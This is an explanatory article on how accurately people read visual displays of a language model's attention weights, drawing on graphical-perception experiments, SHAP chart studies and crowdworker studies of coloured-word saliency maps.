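# How accurately people read visual displays of a language model's attention

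## What an attention display shows and what it means to read it correctly

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model computes attention weights, numbers from 0 to 1 that set how much it draws on each token in the text. An attention display is any picture of these weights, such as coloured words, bars, connecting lines or a grid of shaded cells. People use these displays to judge which parts of a text a model relied on. Experiments are needed to test whether people read them correctly, and much of the evidence comes from similar displays. Attention is one of several methods that give each input word or pixel an importance score, and a picture of such scores laid over a text or an image is called a saliency map.

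A reviewer checking whether a model that screens job applications relies on gendered words would get a picture like the one in *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence that named the job from each, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. One classifier was a recurrent neural network, an older design that processes text word by word. It gave each word a single attention weight. The paper shows a biography of Bill Gates in which words with larger weights have a stronger colour. "Software" and "architect" stood out, and the network predicted "software engineer".

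If the reviewer saw the same display for a woman's application, they would look for colour on "she" and "her", and might clear the model if those words were pale. De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested the network without a display. They removed first names, swapped the other gendered words for their opposites and left everything else alone, and 4.6% of the network's predictions changed. The reviewer needs a rate like this, which a coloured biography doesn't show.

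### How a model computes the weights

Most current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own set of weights. A head forms a list of numbers called a query for the token it is updating, and another list called a key for each token it can draw on. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, describes the query as the information a position seeks and the key as the information a position offers. The head multiplies the query and each key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a constant. The resulting score can be any number.

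A function called the softmax then turns scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

weight of token j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all available tokens

In the invented sentence "She taught physics", one head, when updating "physics", might compute a score of 2 for "She", 1 for "taught" and 0 for "physics" itself. Raising e to each score gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

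Weights are shares of a fixed total, so each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. If one more token, with a score of 4, is added to the front of the sentence, the weights become 0.83 for the new token, 0.11 for "She", 0.04 for "taught" and 0.02 for "physics". The weight of "She" drops from 0.67 to 0.11 although its score is still 2. A word may therefore look pale because its own score is low or because another token scored much higher.

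The head then multiplies each token's value vector, a third list of numbers, by that token's weight and adds up the results. The layer combines the output of all its heads and passes it to the next layer, which repeats the calculation on vectors that already mix information from several words. A reviewer who wants a single picture has to pick one layer and one head, and even BERT-Large, a model from 2018, has 384 heads.

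### Drawing the same three numbers

A visual encoding is the visible property that represents a number, such as length, position, colour or size. The table shows how the weights from the example would look in several encodings. The scales are arbitrary, as in real displays, where a designer has to choose them.

| Visual encoding | "She" (0.67) | "taught" (0.24) | "physics" (0.09) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
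| Background colour | strong tint, 67% saturation | pale tint, 24% | almost white, 9% |
| Font darkness | dark grey | light grey | barely legible |
| Font size, from 10 to 20 points | 16.7 points | 12.4 points | 10.9 points |
| Bar, 100 pixels for a weight of 1 | 67 pixels | 24 pixels | 9 pixels |
| Connecting line, 10 pixels thick for a weight of 1 | 6.7 pixels | 2.4 pixels | 0.9 pixels |
| Matrix | dark cell | light cell | almost white cell |

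The bars keep the true ratios between weights, while the font-size scale makes the differences look smaller. The weight of "She" is more than seven times that of "physics", but its letters are only about one and a half times as tall, because a word with a weight near zero still has to be readable.

In *Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting*, Handler, Blodgett and O'Connor (2016) considered most of these options for showing scores from topic models and text classifiers, rather than attention. They chose colour after preliminary trials, but noted that it can fail colour-blind readers. They found text of mixed sizes hard to read and underlines visually busy, thought that bold and italics could carry little information, and mentioned bars beside the words as an alternative. These are designers' judgements, unsupported by measurements of readers.

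Connecting lines show which token is drawing on the others, which coloured words do not. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, presented an open-source tool that lists the tokens twice, side by side. Lines run from each token on the left to the tokens it draws on at the right. A heavier line means a larger weight, and each head has its own colour. In the example, three lines would run from "physics". Vig used the tool on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, with the text "The doctor asked the nurse a question" followed by "She" or "He". In one head, "She" had a strong line to "nurse", while "He" drew more on "doctor".

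A matrix shows all of one head's weights, with a row for each token that draws and a column for each token drawn on (DeRose, Wang and Berger, *Attention Flows*, 2020). The three weights of the example form the bottom row. Every row sums to 1 but columns have no fixed total, so a viewer has to know which way to read the matrix. GPT-2 and other models that generate text from left to right let a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the row for "She", the first token, has a single weight of 1, and that cell is dark whatever the head has learned. DeRose and colleagues preferred to show attention as rings, one per layer, with the token that BERT uses for classification at the centre, so that a user could trace attention back from the decision towards the input.

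A coloured sentence can show only one row of such a matrix, or an average of many rows. This was not a limitation for De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose network had one weight per word. With a transformer, someone has to choose which row or average to show before the reviewer sees the display.

### Reading, influence and behaviour

Suppose the reviewer sees a strongly coloured "She" and reports that the screening model treats women differently. To get there, the reviewer read a value or a pattern from the display, took the attention weight as a measure of the word's influence on the output, and then drew a conclusion about how the model behaves. Any one of these steps can be wrong even when the other two are sound.

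Reading error is the difference between the value or pattern that a display shows and what the viewer reports seeing. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) gave words in short English reviews random importance scores, showed the scores as colour, and asked crowdworkers how important a given word had been to the model. Short words tended to get lower ratings, even though the colour was meant to show importance. In "She taught physics", the tint behind "She" covers three characters and the tint behind "physics" covers seven, so this bias would lower the rating of "She", the word the reviewer cares about. Bar charts removed the effect of word length. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that the colouring of adjacent words can also shift a word's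 rating.

How much a reading error matters depends on what the reviewer needs to know. Someone who only needs to know which of three words has the largest weight can misread 0.67 as 0.5 and still answer correctly.

Someone who reads a weight accurately can still misjudge the token's influence, because the head multiplies each weight by a transformed vector, and these vectors differ in length. If the vector for "She" had length 0.5 and the one for "taught" had length 4 (invented values), their contributions would have lengths of about 0.33 and 0.98, and "taught" would matter more to this head despite its smaller weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in BERT-base, a 2018 model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Tokens that mark the end of a passage received very large weights but contributed little, because larger weights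 on them went with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69). Commas and full stops showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Among all other tokens the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), so the weights were not equally misleading for all tokens.

Similarly, large language models put heavy weight on the first token of a text, a pattern that researchers call an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that the sink helps a model avoid mixing information between tokens too much. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that models without a special start marker also have sinks. A display of a head with a sink would look like the four-token version of the example, with 0.83 on the first token and faint colour on everything else. Calling the sink empty is probably too strong, though, because *BOS Summary* (2026),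 a paper on models that handle both images and text, cites a recent argument that the sink carries global information that shapes the output.

Correcting for vector length solves only part of the problem, because a contribution to one head is not the same as an effect on the final prediction. The reviewer wants faithful importance scores, meaning scores that reflect what changed the model's output, but researchers dispute how faithful attention weights are.

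A viewer can read a faithful attention display correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model's behaviour. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a second version of their network on biographies without first names, pronouns or titles such as "Mr", so a reviewer would find no "she" in its displays. But for every occupation this version put larger weights on the word "women" than the original network did, with a similar pattern for "husband" and "mother". For some occupations it was still markedly better at recognising members of one gender than of the other. Nor does colour on a gendered word establish unequal treatment, because the network still gave weight to "women" in occupations where it recognised men and women about equally well. De-Arteaga and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they counted correct predictions by gender and compared weights across a large test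 set.

### What different studies measure

Experiments on displays measure one of three things, and their results are easy to confuse.

In a reading test, the experimenter knows the numbers behind the picture and asks viewers what they see. Schuff and colleagues had 50 crowdworkers rate one word in each of 150 sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, which gave 7,500 ratings. The displayed scores were random, which was sensible because participants could not do well by guessing which words a reasonable model would use. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that no rule determines which shade of colour should get a 5, so no single rating is right or wrong. They therefore tested whether features that should be irrelevant, such as word length, affected the ratings. This method can show that a distortion exists, but not how large it is in units of weight. A question with a definite answer, such as which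 word has the largest weight, lets the experimenter calculate an error rate. Neither kind of test measures faithfulness, which limits what it can show but also means that its results still apply when the model is replaced.

Studies of task performance test whether people decide better with the display than without it. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave 600 people recruited online 14 biographies and a classifier's recommendation for each, and asked them to decide whether each biography belonged to a professor or a teacher. One group saw no highlighting, another saw job-related words highlighted and another saw gendered words highlighted. The highlighting was based on LIME, which estimates how much each word counted towards a prediction, rather than on attention. Mean accuracy was 59.5% without highlighting,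 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, but the differences were not statistically significant. The classifier was correct on 8 of the 14 biographies, so a participant who always followed it would have scored 57%.

A null result like this does not show whether participants misread the colours or read them well but had no use for what they learned. Schoeffer and colleagues used logistic regressions, which are simple classifiers, so that the highlighted words would be faithful to the model. Unfaithful highlights are therefore a less likely explanation. A positive result would also have been ambiguous, because people can become more accurate just by following a good recommendation more often.

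Ratings record what viewers think of a display or of the model behind it. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, two groups saw identical recommendations with different words highlighted. The group shown job-related words in colour rated the fairness of the classifier's procedures at 3.53 out of 5, while the group shown gendered words in colour rated it at 2.54. The lower rating is defensible, since the question concerned procedures and many people object to the use of gender. But participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, against 31% for those who gave the highest, and they were no better at identifying the wrong ones.

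Ratings of helpfulness have the same weakness. Someone can misread every bar in a chart and still sincerely call it helpful, so these ratings are evidence of whether people will want to use a display, not of whether they read it accurately. Much of the support for attention tools is similarly weak. Vig offered three worked use cases, and DeRose and colleagues offered use cases and user feedback, but none of this evidence shows how often people misread the displays.

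## How precisely people read length, position and colour

For more than forty years, researchers have measured how accurately people read charts. Participants mostly judged bars, dots, circles and patches of colour, without having to read a sentence or assess a language model. The results are still useful because attention displays use the same visual encodings.

### The ranking and its error measure

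Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, broke chart reading down into ten elementary judgements and proposed an order from most to least accurate:

1. position along a common scale
2. position along scales that are not aligned
3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

When bars share a baseline, a viewer can compare the positions of their tops. When they start at different heights, as in the middle of a stacked chart, the viewer has to compare lengths. Cleveland and McGill left hue out of their ranking of how accurately people read visual cues because red, green and blue have no single natural order from small to large. The tinted words and shaded matrices of attention displays belong in the last group of that ranking, shading and colour saturation.

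To test parts of this order, they marked two elements of a chart and asked people what percentage the smaller was of the larger, a task that Heer, in *Visualization Evaluation of the Masses, by the Masses, and for the Masses*, presents alongside the original charts. For the earlier example "She taught physics", the question would be how long the 24-pixel bar for "taught" is compared with the 67-pixel bar for "She", and the right answer is 36%. The error of each answer is

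error = log2(|judged percentage − true percentage| + 1/8)

If the true value is 40% and someone answers 48%, the error is 8 points and the score is log2(8 + 1/8), or about 3.0. An error of 4 points scores about 2.0 and an error of 16 points about 4.0, so a difference of 1 between the scores for two encodings means that errors are roughly twice as large on one of them. The logarithm also keeps a few wild guesses from dominating the average. Adding 1/8 avoids taking the logarithm of zero when an answer is exact, and gives that answer a score of −3.

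The measure ignores the direction of an error, so if the true value is 40%, answers of 32% and 48% score the same. Two encodings can therefore have the same average error even if people always overestimate one and make scattered mistakes on the other. The difference matters because a designer can correct a consistent overestimate by rescaling the marks.

One of Cleveland and McGill's experiments compared position with length in five types of bar chart, using ten pairs of values in which the smaller was between 17.8% and 82.5% of the larger. Another compared position in bar charts with angle in pie charts. The results supported ranking position above length and angle, but neither experiment tested colour. Cleveland and McGill ranked colour saturation last based on their own reasoning, trials with various graphs and older research on perception.

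Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the 1984 work with crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Five of their seven kinds of judgement came from that work and covered position and length, while the other two covered angle and the area of circles. Although Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) criticise the whole approach, they say in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* that the ranking largely held. *An experiment in graphical perception*, a follow-up to the 1984 work, reports a similar order for six judgements. People judged two kinds of position most accurately, then length, then angle and slope, and area least accurately. Accuracy also depended on the distance between the objects people compared.

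None of these experiments had people estimate quantities from colour. Reda and colleagues describe the 1984 ranking, "with color at the bottom", as empirical, but colour's place in it was a prediction.

### Measuring colour directly

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, measured colour alongside the other encodings. Their 105 crowdworkers saw one mark at a time in a square frame without axes, labels or gridlines, and typed its value as a percentage of the maximum (or in degrees, for tilt and curvature). In some position trials, they instead estimated the difference between dots on two lines. Before each block of trials, participants saw the full range of the encoding, such as a colour bar from 0% to 100%. Each participant gave two answers per encoding.

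Lee and colleagues used the 1984 formula but expressed values as fractions from 0 to 1, so their scores are not comparable with those from 1984. For example, reading 40% as 48% scores about −2.3 instead of 3.0. An exact answer still scores −3, while random answers average about −1.33. The last column of the table gives a typical error in percentage points of the full range, calculated by undoing the logarithm. This is somewhat lower than an ordinary average would be.

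| What participants judged | Mean log error | Typical error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position of a dot on one line | −2.240 | 9 |
| Tilt of a line | −2.240 | 9 |
| Length of a centred line | −2.086 | 11 |
| Difference between two positions, lines aligned | −2.029 | 12 |
| Curvature of a line | −2.019 | 12 |
| Colour saturation | −1.843 | 15 |
| Difference between two positions, lines not aligned | −1.791 | 16 |
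| Area of a square | −1.685 | 19 |
| Luminance (black to white) | −1.590 | 21 |

People read colour less precisely than position or length, and luminance came last, but saturation did better than its earlier ranking suggests. Its average error was smaller than that for area, and slightly smaller than that for comparing positions on scales that were not aligned.

An error of 15 points is large for an attention display. On a tint scale from 0 to 1, it equals the gap between "taught" (0.24) and "physics" (0.09). A viewer who sees both words could probably still tell which is darker, because comparing two tints is easier than estimating the value of one.

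Area ranks low in the table for a different reason, which is that people misjudge it in a predictable way. Cleveland and McGill describe the power law of perception, perceived size = k × (actual size)^α, under which people see the true ratio between two sizes only if α is 1. Lee and colleagues found that α = 0.424 best fitted the answers for area, so people would judge a square that covers a quarter of the maximum area to be about 56% of it. They may have been judging the length of the side, which would give 50%. Allowing for this curve improved area's score by 0.531, which brought it close to position and length. The same correction improved saturation by only 0.042 and luminance by 0.032. A designer can therefore resize squares to compensate, but errors in reading colour don't follow such a simple curve.

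### Why a tint is hard to read as a number

A line in a frame has a visible zero and maximum, but a patch of colour has neither unless the designer adds a scale next to it. Participants in Lee and colleagues' experiment had to remember the colour bar from before the trials, and the researchers acknowledge that this accounts for part of the advantage of position and length. Colour has the same disadvantage in an attention display, because a tinted word doesn't show what the strongest possible tint would look like.

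Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested small differences. They added 45 people to the original 105, showed them pairs of marks that differed by up to 10%, and asked whether the two were the same. People became much better at telling lengths apart as the line approached the edge of the frame. The smallest difference in saturation that people noticed grew steadily as saturation increased, so strong tints are the hardest to tell apart. Full saturation did not help as a reference point.

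Lee and colleagues recommend saturation for data with many low values and few high ones. It should suit attention weights fairly well, since they sum to 1 and most of them in a long text have to be small. But on a colour scale from 0 to 1, most words in a long text would be nearly white. A tool can instead give the largest weight in each text the full colour, but then the same tint stands for different weights in different texts, which will mislead a reviewer who compares two job applications by eye.

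Colours also look different depending on what surrounds them. The same grey looks lighter on a black background than on a white one, and a pale word can look paler between two strongly coloured neighbours. This may be one reason Jacovi and colleagues found that the colouring of adjacent words shifts a word's rating.

Properties of a colour can also interfere with each other. When Lee and colleagues varied luminance at random, the log error in reading saturation rose from −1.843 to −1.545, or from about 15 to 22 points. Varying saturation had little effect on judgements of luminance. In most coloured text, a stronger tint is also darker, so the two properties change together, which may help the viewer. Varying the colour of a line hardly affected judgements of its length. A bar can therefore show a weight by its length and use colour for something else, such as which attention head the weight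 came from.

### Finding the strongest word quickly

A reviewer often starts with the simpler question of which words stand out, and the ranking of visual features changes for this task. Lee and colleagues showed people 20 marks for a tenth of a second and asked whether one differed from the rest. People did best with area, at 91.7% correct, with hue close behind. They did only moderately well with length, which ranked fifth even with area left out, although they read length precisely when they had time.

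This supports using size or colour to draw the eye to the most heavily weighted word, but it gives weaker support to the usual attention display, in which coloured words mostly vary in the strength of one hue. People detected differences in saturation and luminance much less reliably than differences in hue, with a gap of about 13 percentage points between hue and luminance. To make one word easy to find, giving it a different hue should work better than a darker tint. A larger font should also work, although Handler and colleagues thought that text of mixed sizes was hard to read.

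These detection rates are probably higher than people would achieve with text. Participants knew in advance whether to look for a difference in size, colour or something else, and all the other marks were identical, whereas words already vary in length and shape. Lee and colleagues also note that the larger squares covered more of the screen, so people may have noticed the extra ink rather than the size.

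### How the rest of the display affects one reading

*The Whole Warps the Parts* (Corbett and Anthony, 2026) examines how surrounding marks affect the reading of a single mark. Participants saw nine grey circles for half a second and then judged one of them, which was always about a centimetre across. The other eight were smaller on average in some trials and larger in others.

When people knew beforehand which circle to judge, their answers moved away from the average of the display. The circle seemed larger among small ones and smaller among large ones, and the two readings differed by about 2.5% of its diameter. When no circle was pointed out and participants had to say whether a test circle had appeared anywhere in the display, their answers moved towards the average, with a difference of about 13%. The pattern was the same for bars that stood for votes in fictional precincts, with differences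 of about 3% and 17%. Each experiment had only 23 or 24 participants.

Someone who opens an attention display to check "she" is like the people who knew their target. If the same holds for tints, the surrounding words would slightly exaggerate how much "she" differs from them, but an exaggeration of 2 or 3% would rarely change the reader's conclusion. A reviewer who skims several displays and later reports from memory which weights were high might make a larger mistake and remember extreme weights as less extreme than they were. These findings may not carry over fully to attention displays, because the circles vanished before people answered, whereas an attention display normally stays on the screen. People were also asked a different question when nobody pointed out a target, so Corbett and Anthony cannot fully separate the effect of not knowing where to look from the effect of the different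 question.

Reda and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers should stop testing encodings one by one. People reading a chart are often looking for a pattern across many marks, but the ranking is based on the assumption that they work backwards from each mark to its number. The pattern depends on the data and on small details of design as well as on the encoding. Their best example comes from earlier experiments in which people tried to find the odd one out among four coloured maps of data. A rainbow scale worked best when the odd map differed in its overall distribution, but shades of a single blue worked best when it differed in one local feature. The task and the type of data were the same in both cases, so a ranking of encodings could not have predicted the reversal.

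They propose feeding the image itself to a computational model of human vision and checking whether the relevant pattern survives. So far they have demonstrated this for judgements of correlation in scatterplots, which are very different from text. In a related criticism, Long (2026) argues in *Computational Models of Visualization Perception* that a ranking cannot predict how large a viewer's error will be for a particular chart, dataset and task.

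This objection matters more for some attention displays than for others. A reviewer who wants to know how strong the tint on "she" is has to read one value from one mark, which is the task the ranking covers. Someone looking at the matrix of a whole head is looking for a pattern, such as a diagonal stripe or a dark column under the first token. The experiments with coloured maps are closer to that task than any test of single marks, and they give no reason to expect one colour scale to be best for every pattern.

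### Three charts of the same importance scores

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested charts of importance scores, which brings their work closer to attention displays. SHAP gives each input a positive or negative share of the difference between a model's prediction and its average prediction, and the shares add up to that difference. The model in this study was a set of decision trees, not a language model, and it predicted house prices in Boston from 12 inputs, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms.

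A bar chart shows each share as a separate bar. A waterfall plot joins the bars end to end, from the average price to the predicted one. A force plot places all the shares along one line, with positive shares on one side of the prediction and negative shares on the other. In the first experiment, 267 people with at least a bachelor's degree each used two of the three charts, one for each of two houses. They answered nine questions per chart: two about which inputs were most or least important, four about positive and negative effects, and three about the combined effect of several inputs.

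Collaris and colleagues expected the more elaborate charts to help, and fitted a regression to the answers. The table gives the chance that a typical participant would answer correctly, calculated from the regression coefficients.

| Chart | Importance | Positive or negative effect | Combined effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

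The waterfall plot did not differ significantly from the bar chart on the first house, even for questions about combined effects, which it is designed to show. It did slightly better on the second house. The force plot was worse for questions about importance and combined effects, but mainly when participants saw it first. The difference disappeared after they had practised with another chart.

A follow-up with 279 more people (546 in total) tested a redesigned waterfall plot that ran from top to bottom and a redesigned force plot with its positive shares on the right. Neither change produced a notable improvement. The gap between the force plot and the others seemed smaller this time, though the evidence was weak. Collaris and colleagues recommend avoiding force plots and tentatively prefer bar charts because they are simpler. That seems reasonable, but the force plot was also the only horizontal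 one, so its layout may have caused some of the difficulty.

Participants' self-rated familiarity with charts, enjoyment of hard thinking and knowledge of AI had no strong or consistent effect on which chart worked best for them. In the combined data, people who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Expert reviewers may therefore still need testing, although self-ratings are a crude measure of expertise. Even so, people who found a chart more informative tended to score higher.

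One quiz question asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain input increased. The correct choice was "You cannot tell", because SHAP scores don't show this, but 91% of participants said that the price would rise or fall. Redesigning the bars would not fix this mistake. Participants may well have read the chart correctly and then used common sense about crime and house prices. A reviewer who sees a large weight on "she" and assumes that the decision would change without it makes the same kind of mistake.

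The results apply only partly to attention displays. All three charts show scores by length and position, so we can't tell from the experiment how tinted words would have compared. Attention weights have no sign, so the four questions about positive and negative effects don't apply to them. The questions about combined effects are still relevant, because weights within a head add up and a reader might want to know how much of the total falls on "she", "her" and "women" together. With bar charts, people answered such questions correctly only about half the time.

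### Bars and tints in running text

People should still read position more accurately than colour when the marks belong to words, because they do so both in charts with axes and in tests of bare marks. But bars above the words in a sentence share a baseline only within one line of text. When the text wraps, the viewer has to compare positions on separate scales, where Lee and colleagues found a typical error of 16 points, compared with 12 on a common scale. That is about as bad as reading saturation. The bars may also be far apart, which affects accuracy. Putting the words in a vertical list with bars beside them restores the common baseline but breaks up the sentence that the reviewer needs to read.

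Tinting the words keeps the sentence intact and may be good enough for finding the few heavily weighted ones. Participants in the perception experiments did not have to read, so those experiments could not have detected the effect of word length that Schuff and colleagues found with coloured words, or any effect of the words' meaning. The sizes of the errors also depend on the set-up. For example, people might do better with a colour scale next to the text than the participants who had to remember one.

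Where exact values matter, a display can print the number beside the word so that viewers don't have to estimate it. Cleveland and McGill accepted that a table would be better than any graph if precision were the only goal, and Corbett and Anthony recommend giving viewers direct access to the values. Printing numbers works for a sentence of a dozen words, but the full attention matrix for a 500-token text has 250,000 cells, so viewers have to rely on colour.

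## How crowdworkers misread coloured words in a sentence

Schuff and colleagues tested how laypeople read coloured words in three studies in 2022. The same five researchers, publishing as Jacovi and colleagues, added two more sets of ratings in 2023. None of the importance scores behind the colours were attention weights, but a sentence coloured by attention looks the same, and readers likewise have to judge each word's importance from its colour.

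### The question and the random scores

In the first study, the 50 crowdworkers saw the 150 sentences from English reviews one at a time, in random order. The supposed model was judging whether each review was positive or negative. For example, under "Great Service, Thanks Don." the researchers asked how important the word "Don" had been to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). Participants could add a comment.

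Schuff and colleagues drew new random scores between 0 and 1 for each participant and used them as the saturation of a red background. They wanted ratings for the whole range of tints, and they point out that a model's real scores may look senseless too, because its reasoning may be senseless. Random scores also make the results easier to interpret, because a long or emotional word is no more likely to be strongly coloured than any other. In real scores for a review, emotional words such as "horrible" would often have strong colours, so a high rating for "horrible" could come from the tint or from the word.

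The sentences appeared in a fixed-width font, so the coloured area grew in proportion to the length of the word. Participants received no training, because the researchers wanted to see whether answers changed with practice. The researchers hid three trap questions in the last two thirds of the session and replaced one participant who failed all three. They also dropped 58 ratings because the word had 20 or more characters or the answer took a minute or longer, which left 7,442.

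The second study repeated the design with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings. This time the supposed model was checking facts. The sentences were longer than the English reviews, and the scores were again random.

### How the statistical model separates colour from other influences

Schuff and colleagues analysed the ratings with an ordinal generalised additive mixed model. It treats each rating as the visible result of a hidden score, which is a sum of separate influences:

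hidden score = f1(colour strength) + f2(word length) + f3(sentence length) + … + participant + sentence

Each f is a curve estimated from the ratings. The participant term allows for people who rate everything high or react unusually strongly to colour, and the sentence term does the same for odd sentences. The model divides the hidden scale into seven intervals, one for each possible rating. In the English study, a hidden score below −1 corresponds to a rating of 1, a score between −1 and 1.31 to a rating of 2, and so on up to 7 for anything above 9.22. One step on the rating scale therefore corresponds to about two units on the hidden scale.

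To estimate the curve for word length, the statistical model in effect compares one participant's ratings of words that have the same tint and appear in equally long sentences. If length makes no difference, the curve is flat. The procedure also flattens any curve that the ratings don't clearly support. The comparison assumes that a medium red should get the same rating on "Don" as on "electrician", but it doesn't require knowing what that rating should be.

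The statistical model for the English study also included interactions between all 28 pairs of its eight numerical factors, and 11 were significant. The effect of word length changed with the strength of the colour and with how common the word was, so a designer can't correct for it by making all short words darker by a fixed amount. With so many tests, one or two results would be significant by chance, so an effect found in several studies deserves more trust than one found only once.

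### Which effects held up

The third study in 2022 used scores from integrated gradients, which gradually changes the input from a blank to the real text and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way. Jacovi and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia. They used random scores for one group and scores from SHAP, the method behind the house-price charts, for another. The table shows which factors had a significant effect on the ratings of coloured words.

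| Factor | English reviews, random | German sentences, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 50 | 25 | 60 | 64 | 36 |
| Colour strength | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Time on task | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
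| Rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no | not tested | not tested |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |

Jacovi and colleagues write that the effect of capital letters also appeared with SHAP scores, but their test statistics don't support this, so the entry in the table is "no".

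Colour strength affected ratings far more than any other factor. In the English study its test statistic was 729, while no other single factor reached 5. These statistics measure the clarity of the evidence rather than the size of the effect, but the curve for colour also covered by far the widest range on the hidden scale. Participants used the display and gave darker words higher ratings. The curve rose steadily until near full saturation, where people also have the most trouble telling tints apart.

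Word length is the best-supported distortion, since it affected all five sets of ratings. In English, ratings for the same tint rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. In German, they rose and then levelled off at around 15 characters. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people respond to the size of the coloured area, which would explain the rise. They have no firm explanation for the fall, and they only conjecture that German differs because its words are longer.

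Ratings also rose gradually during the session. English ratings were still rising at the 150th sentence, while German ratings levelled off about halfway through. The researchers think that people hold back high ratings at first to leave room for darker reds that may come later. The longer German sentences showed more tints at once, so those participants may have settled on a scale sooner. Neither explanation has been tested directly. A reviewer working through a stack of applications could therefore rate the same tint lower in the morning than in the afternoon.

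In the first two studies, people gave words of the same tint lower ratings in longer sentences. Schuff and colleagues propose that a longer sentence contains a wider range of tints, which makes people reluctant to give a 7 when they can't see what the maximum looks like. With attention weights, this would make an existing problem worse, since words in a long text are already paler. But the effect was missing from the other three sets of ratings.

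In the English study, people gave a word a lower rating for the same tint if other words in the sentence were darker. The researchers conclude that people judge tints relative to each other, and some participants' comments support this. One participant counted four shades in a sentence, took the word in question to be the third darkest and answered 3. The effect did not appear in the German study or with random scores on Wikipedia sentences, possibly for a statistical reason. When random scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a word's score in a long sentence almost determines its rank from darkest to palest, so the statistical model can hardly separate the effects of score and rank.

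Participants gave strongly positive and strongly negative words higher ratings than neutral ones, and gave slightly positive words the lowest ratings. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as substitution, in which people asked what mattered to the model partly answer with what would matter to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, explaining that it was unclear why a full stop would be important.

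The effect of grammatical role seems similar. It was significant in all three sets of ratings in which the supposed model was checking facts, and in neither of the two with reviews. In German, numbers and time expressions such as "today" got some of the highest ratings, and people would look at these words if they were checking a fact themselves. A German word written entirely in capitals gained 1.91 units on the hidden scale, about one step on the rating scale, although that estimate is very uncertain. A capital first letter added about a quarter of a step.

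Very pale tints caused a different mistake. Some participants read a faint red as no colour, although its score was low rather than zero. An attention display of a long text consists mostly of such tints, so a viewer may notice only a few important words and miss that the head spread much of its weight thinly over all the others.

### Bars and corrected colours

The third study also tested two remedies. Sixty new participants gave 9,000 ratings of sentences from English reviews, with scores for a sentiment classifier called SST2-base. Each participant saw 50 sentences with plain colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars, and the order of the displays varied between participants. Each display therefore received about 3,000 ratings, fewer than half as many as in the first study. Some of the effects missing from the integrated-gradients column of the table may have been too weak to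 detect with so few ratings.

The bars were in a strip separate from the text, with 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. Long words no longer had more ink than short ones, and the effect of word length disappeared. The researchers expected the visible top and bottom to also stop people from judging words relative to each other, but the effect of rank remained, and its test statistic was higher with bars (6.6) than with plain colours (2.1). Word frequency also still affected ratings, and position in the sentence had a significant effect with bars but not with plain colours.

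Overall, ratings were about 0.4 steps lower with bars. Schuff and colleagues rightly do not call this an improvement or a loss, because there is no correct rating to compare with. Users may also resist a change to bars, since *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) reports that users found them less helpful than coloured backgrounds.

For the corrected colours, the researchers used the statistical model from the English study to predict how people would rate each word. They then computed

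bias = predicted score of the word in its sentence − predicted score of a reference word with the original tint

The procedure makes a word paler if its bias is positive, meaning people will probably overrate it, and darker if its bias is negative. Changing one word's shade can alter the rank of all the others, so the procedure goes through the sentence repeatedly, making smaller changes each time. In the review "many thanks 2scompany ..." it made "thanks" paler and everything else darker, including the dots.

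The procedure removed 100% of the predicted bias in "Horrible service." and 76% in the one-word review "Rubbish". These percentages come from the same statistical model that made the corrections, so only the new ratings could show whether people read the colours any better.

Correcting the colours had mixed results. Schuff and colleagues report that corrected colours removed the upward drift over time, and the curve for time was flat with those colours. However, plain colours had no significant drift in this study either (p = 0.26), so there may have been little to remove. Word length still distorted the ratings, but its curve had a different shape. Sentence length, sentiment and capital letters had significant effects with corrected colours but not with plain ones. People also rated words about 0.7 steps higher overall with corrected colours, mainly because they gave more importance to words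 with low scores.

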